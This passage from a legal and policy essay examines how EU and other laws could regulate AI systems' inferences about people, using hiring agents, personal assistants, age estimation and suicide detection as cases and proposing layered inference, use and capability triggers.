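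| Tools | Weak: the agent can write an ordinary program that does the scoring | Weak: a small model can buy what it can't infer | Holds if bought conclusions count too | Strong: e-mails and purchases leave a record |
| Several agents | Uncertain: some parts may be ordinary software | Weak: each model may be below the threshold | Holds if the law looks at the joint result | Holds if the law looks at the joint purpose |

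The biggest change for regulators is probably that people can now instruct these systems in plain language. An employer that wanted to screen out likely union organisers used to need labelled examples and an engineer. Now a manager can type "flag anyone who might stir up the works council". This leaves no new model to inspect, but the objective is written in the instruction. If the employer keeps its logs, they are good evidence that it set out to evaluate people.

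Fine-tuning mostly escapes rules based on compute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of personnel records takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

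If the original training took 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a third of that is 50,000 times what the vendor used. The vendor taught the model to rank people but has no duties as a model provider. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that a company that only builds a model into its product has just the duties for AI systems.

Memory increases what a system can infer about a particular person, again without more training. If 2% of people have a trait, and a clue is 1.3 times as common among them as among everyone else, one such clue raises the probability of the trait to only 2.6%. Twenty independent clues multiply the odds by 1.3^20, or about 190, which raises the probability to about 80%. Real clues overlap, so twenty of them would raise it less, but an assistant with a year of someone's chats may have hundreds.

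Technique-based rules may not cover a program that an agent writes. The agent can study past hires, write a short program that awards points for experience and deducts them for employment gaps, and run it on every applicant. If the employer then switches off the agent and keeps the program, the result is version (a) again, which may fall outside the AI Act even though a model chose the points. An inference-based trigger could still cover the program.

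### Products with no single purpose

The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general assistant has no single purpose, so a provider could try to avoid the high-risk rules for hiring by never mentioning hiring.

Under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, if a provider presents a system as broadly usable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will presume that those uses are part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies especially when the system can plainly do such tasks and people can be expected to use it for them. A sentence in the terms of service that forbids using the system for hiring isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote that use. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) says more cautiously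 that the purpose of such systems "may potentially" include high-risk uses.

The presumption is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. The Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, but the draft treats a foreseeable use as a sign that the provider intended it. A court might accept this inference for a provider that advertises its assistant as able to do anything, but it would be harder to accept for one that said nothing about hiring.

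The presumption is also over-inclusive in Schuett's sense, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the system for a listed purpose. An assistant that people use almost entirely for recipes and homework could be classified as high-risk because it can also rank job applicants.

Providers can avoid this by clearly excluding hiring in all their materials, and many probably will. If the employer uses the assistant to pick five applicants anyway, it has changed the system's purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, the employer takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management for a system it didn't build. This may deter some employers, but it won't produce good tests, because the employer has the least access to the model.

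Lawyers are still working out how to divide these duties. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers from fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and allocates duties by principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. In version (c), the control principle would make the vendor responsible for the ranking criteria it trained into the model and the employer responsible for the instructions it typed. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

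### Four agents and one shortlist

When four agents share the work, one might copy facts from the résumés into a table, a second compare the table with the job description, a third write summaries and a fourth book interviews. Copying facts is the kind of narrow procedural task that Article 6(3) can exempt from the high-risk rules. A vendor might therefore hope to avoid those rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless.

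The draft guidelines don't allow this. The European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual. This includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. The copying agent loses its exemption because its table feeds the ranking.

The booking agent is a harder case. One paragraph of the draft lets procedural and preparatory parts keep their exemption if they are genuinely separable and don't feed outputs that materially influence the decision. Booking interviews after a manager has approved the five names seems to qualify. But a later paragraph removes the exemption from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", which, read literally, includes the booking agent. The first paragraph makes more sense, because letting software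 choose the interview day leaves nobody worse off.

Judging the agents together also makes inferences easier to detect. The first agent might record that an applicant speaks Tamil, and the second might lower her score for "communication" without mentioning language or ethnicity. Neither output looks like an inference about ethnicity, but a matched-pair test of the whole system could reveal ethnicity's effect on the score.

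The approach works best when one company assembled the agents. The draft refers to components that someone has configured for a listed use, but an agent with web access could find another company's agent during a task and delegate the scoring to it. The two agents would still serve one purpose, but it isn't clear who would be the provider of the combined system. Official advice on this may not come soon. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents in November as one possible subject for its future work.

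### Personal agents and other people's secrets

Unlike an employer's agent, a personal agent works for a private individual. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases through the accounts its user connects, and it can do so without being asked.

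Whether a personal agent is high-risk under the AI Act could depend on its task. The Commission's draft excludes tools that help candidates tailor a CV or find a suitable vacancy from the high-risk category. It includes a platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need a job done, because the ranking affects those people's livelihoods. An agent that picks the most reliable plumber does something similar for one household. According to a footnote in the draft, comparing offers is not enough by itself to make a system high-risk, so the agent could probably compare three quotes by price, but judging which plumber is dependable is closer to the platform's ranking.

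If OpenAI presents Dots in the EU as able to handle any errand, the presumption about broadly usable systems could make the whole product high-risk. OpenAI could exclude choosing tradespeople, but that would be a strange restriction on an agent that makes purchases. The Commission would do better to limit the platform example to systems that rank people for many customers, since a plumber who loses one job to one agent loses much less than one at the bottom of everyone's list. If most households used the same agent, though, its separate choices could add up to the same harm.

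People who email the user present a different problem. Suppose a woman emails her brother to cancel a wine tasting and mentions two clinic appointments. His agent infers that she is pregnant, saves this in its memory and suggests a present. The agent has made an overt inference about the health of someone who never signed up for anything.

Her brother mostly escapes responsibility. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, and the AI Act doesn't count people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. According to its recitals, the GDPR still covers companies that provide the means for such activity.

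OpenAI designed a memory that selects what to keep and an agent that acts unprompted. Its control over these choices is a good reason to treat it as a controller for the stored inference, though the courts haven't settled how this applies to personal agents. OpenAI might argue that it only processes data on the user's instructions, but that would be much more plausible if the brother had asked the agent to work out who in the family was pregnant. If he connects his work account and uses the agent for his job, his employer may also have duties.

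Dickey objected in the IAPP article that companies can't notify people they can't identify. When an agent reads an inbox, the company does have the sister's name and address, but a message telling her that an AI system suspects she is pregnant would be unwelcome and could expose her secret if someone else read it. A better rule would stop the agent from keeping sensitive conclusions about third parties after it finishes the task.

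Dickey also describes a harm that no inbox rule would fix. Alice agrees to share data from a wearable device, the data help a model find a raised cancer risk in her postcode, and her neighbour Bob then faces extra insurance screening. Deleting Alice's data wouldn't help Bob, and he may never learn why the insurer singled him out. A rule about how insurers may use such predictions would protect him better than a right over Alice's data.

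### Solove's case for regulating harm

The law professor Daniel Solove would go much further. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that special protection for sensitive data is a dead end. He considers the categories arbitrary because lawmakers have no coherent theory of what belongs on the list, and he thinks their boundaries are too blurry to be useful. Companies can also easily use ordinary data as a proxy for sensitive data.

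His main argument is that nearly all personal data can count as sensitive, because many privacy laws protect data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait, and machine learning makes such inferences possible from most data. By this reasoning, most organisations are already breaking the law. The calculation with twenty weak clues shows how ordinary data can become sensitive even though no single clue reveals much, and it would be hard to say which clue made it sensitive.

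Solove concludes that the law should protect data in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring it, rather than according to the nature of the data. Under his approach, the employer could store a list of languages with few restrictions but would face strict rules if it used the list to rank applicants for a job that doesn't require those languages.

He is largely right about Article 9 as the CJEU reads it, and general-purpose models strengthen his argument. But the argument applies much more to rules about what someone *could* infer than to rules about what a system *does* infer. Almost every résumé could reveal ethnicity, but far fewer are screened by an agent that marks applicants down for it. A rule triggered only by inferences that a system stores, passes on or uses would therefore not cover all data.

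Harm is also difficult to judge beforehand. An employer that buys version (c) can find out whether its agent scores applicants for reliability, but to estimate how much those scores will hurt them, it has to predict what will happen in their lives. Solove could answer that negligence law routinely requires such judgements, but victims of negligence usually know that something has happened to them. A rejected applicant rarely learns what the agent concluded about her, so she is unlikely to sue.

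People also disagree about values here. If an employer learns from its agent that someone is pregnant and does nothing with the information, some people would say no harm has occurred, while others think the employer has already wronged her by finding out. A law based on harm has to settle this question, and a list of protected traits settles it in advance. The list is crude, but it reflects long experience of which traits lead to persecution and discrimination. Lawmakers could keep it as a presumption of high risk without applying it to every document that contains a clue to one of those traits.

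### Tying a model to its purpose

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) worry that a law focused on harm would act too late. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation restricts the reuse of personal data for a new and incompatible purpose, but they argue that it leaves a gap once a developer has anonymised the data or trained a model.

For example, psychiatric patients might volunteer recordings of their speech so that researchers can train a model to detect depression. Someone could later reuse the model to screen job applicants. The patients never agreed to that use, and it would harm people who weren't in the study. According to heise online's *AI models*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's research points to a company that already offers human resources departments software to recognise depressed applicants by their voice.

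*Regulating AI via Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) proposes extending purpose limitation to models, so that a company could use a trained model only for the purpose for which developers trained it and collected the data. The same limit would bind later developers and providers. The paper justifies this as preventive regulation and proposes democratic control over where companies may use predictive and generative AI, by identifying beneficial purposes.

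The AI Act closes part of the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe. A system that screens job applicants' voices for depression will be high-risk from December 2027 because it evaluates candidates. But the Act doesn't clearly ban it, since the workplace ban covers inferring emotions and depression is a health condition. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would stop the reuse even if the employer had tested the system properly.

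Their proposal suits a model with one job, such as the depression detector or version (b), but is much harder to apply to general-purpose models. If a developer can declare the purpose "assist users with any task", the rule allows everything. If regulators demand a narrow purpose, they effectively ban general-purpose models. An employer also no longer needs to reuse the researchers' detector, because it can give a general model a transcript of the interview and ask whether the applicant seems depressed. The answer may be less accurate, but that does little to protect the applicant.

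Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier could reply that this is why society should decide which purposes are acceptable. That would produce a list of permitted uses, whereas Annex III lists uses that carry extra duties. A list of permitted uses would stop harmful uses that lawmakers hadn't foreseen, but it would also stop harmless ones until someone added them. People use a general-purpose model for millions of different requests, so many harmless uses would be blocked in the meantime.

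Their idea works better when it applies to a particular inference, because the purpose would then be narrow even though the model is general. A chatbot that concludes a user is depressed could use that conclusion to answer the user with more care, but not to choose advertisements or advise the user's employer.

### When the law requires an inference

Lawmakers have also begun to demand inferences about people. Since December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A platform may ask for government identification only if it also offers a reasonable alternative, which encourages platforms to estimate age from faces or behaviour. The UK's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use highly effective age checks, and the regulator, Ofcom, accepts facial age estimation as one.

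Suppose the errors in an age estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. If a platform admits everyone who is estimated to be at least 16, about 31% of 15-year-olds get in. Raising the threshold to 19 lets in only about 2% of them, but then 69% of 18-year-olds fail and have to prove their age in some other way. A platform that takes the duty seriously therefore ends up collecting more data about adults too.

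Chatbot operators have similar duties about suicide. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to crisis services. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires a protocol for such referrals. From July 2027, operators in California must also report the number of referrals each year, without personal information.

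Both laws refer to what users *express*. "I want to kill myself" needs little interpretation, but if a user writes that she has given away her cat and won't need a winter coat, the chatbot has to infer whether she is expressing suicidal thoughts. A detector that only searched for explicit phrases would miss such hints, and one that tried to catch them all would flag many people who were just moving to a warmer country.

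The errors are unavoidable because few users are suicidal at any given time. If 1,500 of a million users are, and a chatbot detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, it flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its alarms are right. This is tolerable if the chatbot responds with a kind message and a telephone number, but it would be terrible if the chatbot called the police or told an employer.

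A general ban on inferring people's traits would make age estimation illegal. A narrower ban on inferring special categories of data would still conflict with a duty to detect suicidal users, since suicide risk concerns health. The AI Act distinguishes text from biometric data, so its emotion recognition rules would cover a chatbot that detects distress from the user's tone of voice but not one that detects it from their words. According to Freshfields' summary of the draft, the rules even cover a system that measures customers' satisfaction from their voices.

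So any ban needs exceptions, and each exception needs limits on what happens to the inference afterwards. Under Australia's law, a platform that collects personal information to check age generally can't use it for other purposes without consent, and must destroy it once it has served its purpose. This is close to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's idea, but it restricts the information rather than the model that processed it.

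### Putting the triggers in layers

The AI Act already combines several triggers for regulation. According to the European Parliament, it regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The technique a system uses still helps determine whether it counts as an AI system, and profiling matters only late in the analysis, where it removes an exemption.

A different order would put inferences first.

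- An **inference trigger** would create basic duties. They would apply when a system stores a conclusion about an identifiable person, passes it on or uses it in a decision about them. The person could see it, challenge it and usually have it deleted.
- A **use trigger** would make the duties stricter for decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and housing. The company would have to justify the inferences it relies on and test for effects of traits that the system never states.
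- A **capability trigger** would place duties on the makers of general-purpose models. They would publish how accurately their models infer common traits, and give the companies that build on them the access they need for testing.

The table compares this design with the AI Act and with a law that looks only at use and harm.

| Case | AI Act alone | Use and harm only | Layered design |
|---|---|---|---|
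| A points rule rejects applicants with employment gaps | Probably outside the definition of AI | Covered | Covered, with strict duties, if the total stands for a judgement |
| An agent picks five of two hundred applicants | High-risk | Covered | Covered, with strict duties and tests for unstated traits |
| A chatbot infers diabetes from a message about an insulin pump and uses it only to answer | Not high-risk | Not covered unless it causes harm | Not covered |
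| A personal agent stores the conclusion that the user's sister is pregnant | Not high-risk for that reason | Unclear until someone is harmed | Covered, with basic duties |

The layered design does not cover ordinary reading comprehension because an inference alone does not meet the inference trigger. California's definition of personal information has a similar limit, covering inferences that a business uses to create a profile. The drawback is that a chatbot could give women worse career advice without storing any conclusion about them. Lawmakers would have to decide whether advice counts as a decision, or leave the matter to discrimination and consumer law.

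Rules are also easier to adapt when their severity depends on the task. The European Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses under certain conditions without reopening the whole Act. Task-based rules can also distinguish between similar uses. Freshfields reads the draft as covering evaluations that lead to a grade or qualification, but generally not tools that only give pupils feedback. On that reading, the maths app that selects a pupil's next exercise would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it profiles pupils.

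The compute threshold for requiring model makers to publish test results should be low, because even small models encode people's traits. The Commission's figure for general-purpose models, 10^23 operations, would be a better starting point than the threshold for systemic risk. This modest duty would burden small developers less than the duties for systemic risk.

Each layer adds a boundary that companies can dispute, and the meaning of "uses it in a decision" would be litigated for years. A duty to let people see inferences could also backfire by making companies record conclusions that their systems would otherwise have discarded. The duty should therefore apply only to inferences that a company already keeps, and testing should cover the rest.

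Tests also go out of date whenever a vendor fine-tunes the model or gives the agent a new tool. The AI Act partly addresses this for some deployers of high-risk systems. From December 2027, they must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first use and update the assessment if relevant elements change. According to Uuk, a draft template for these assessments is open for comment until 15 January 2027. A layered law could similarly require inference tests before first use and again after any change that might affect the results.

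Regulators would still rely heavily on what companies report. Uuk describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who complain that the most demanding duties for powerful models depend on providers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. A claim about how well a model infers ethnicity would be easier to check than a claim about training compute, because a regulator can rerun the test without seeing the company's records. Testing the employer's whole agent would take more cooperation, since the regulator would need the agent's instructions, its memory and a safe copy of its tools.
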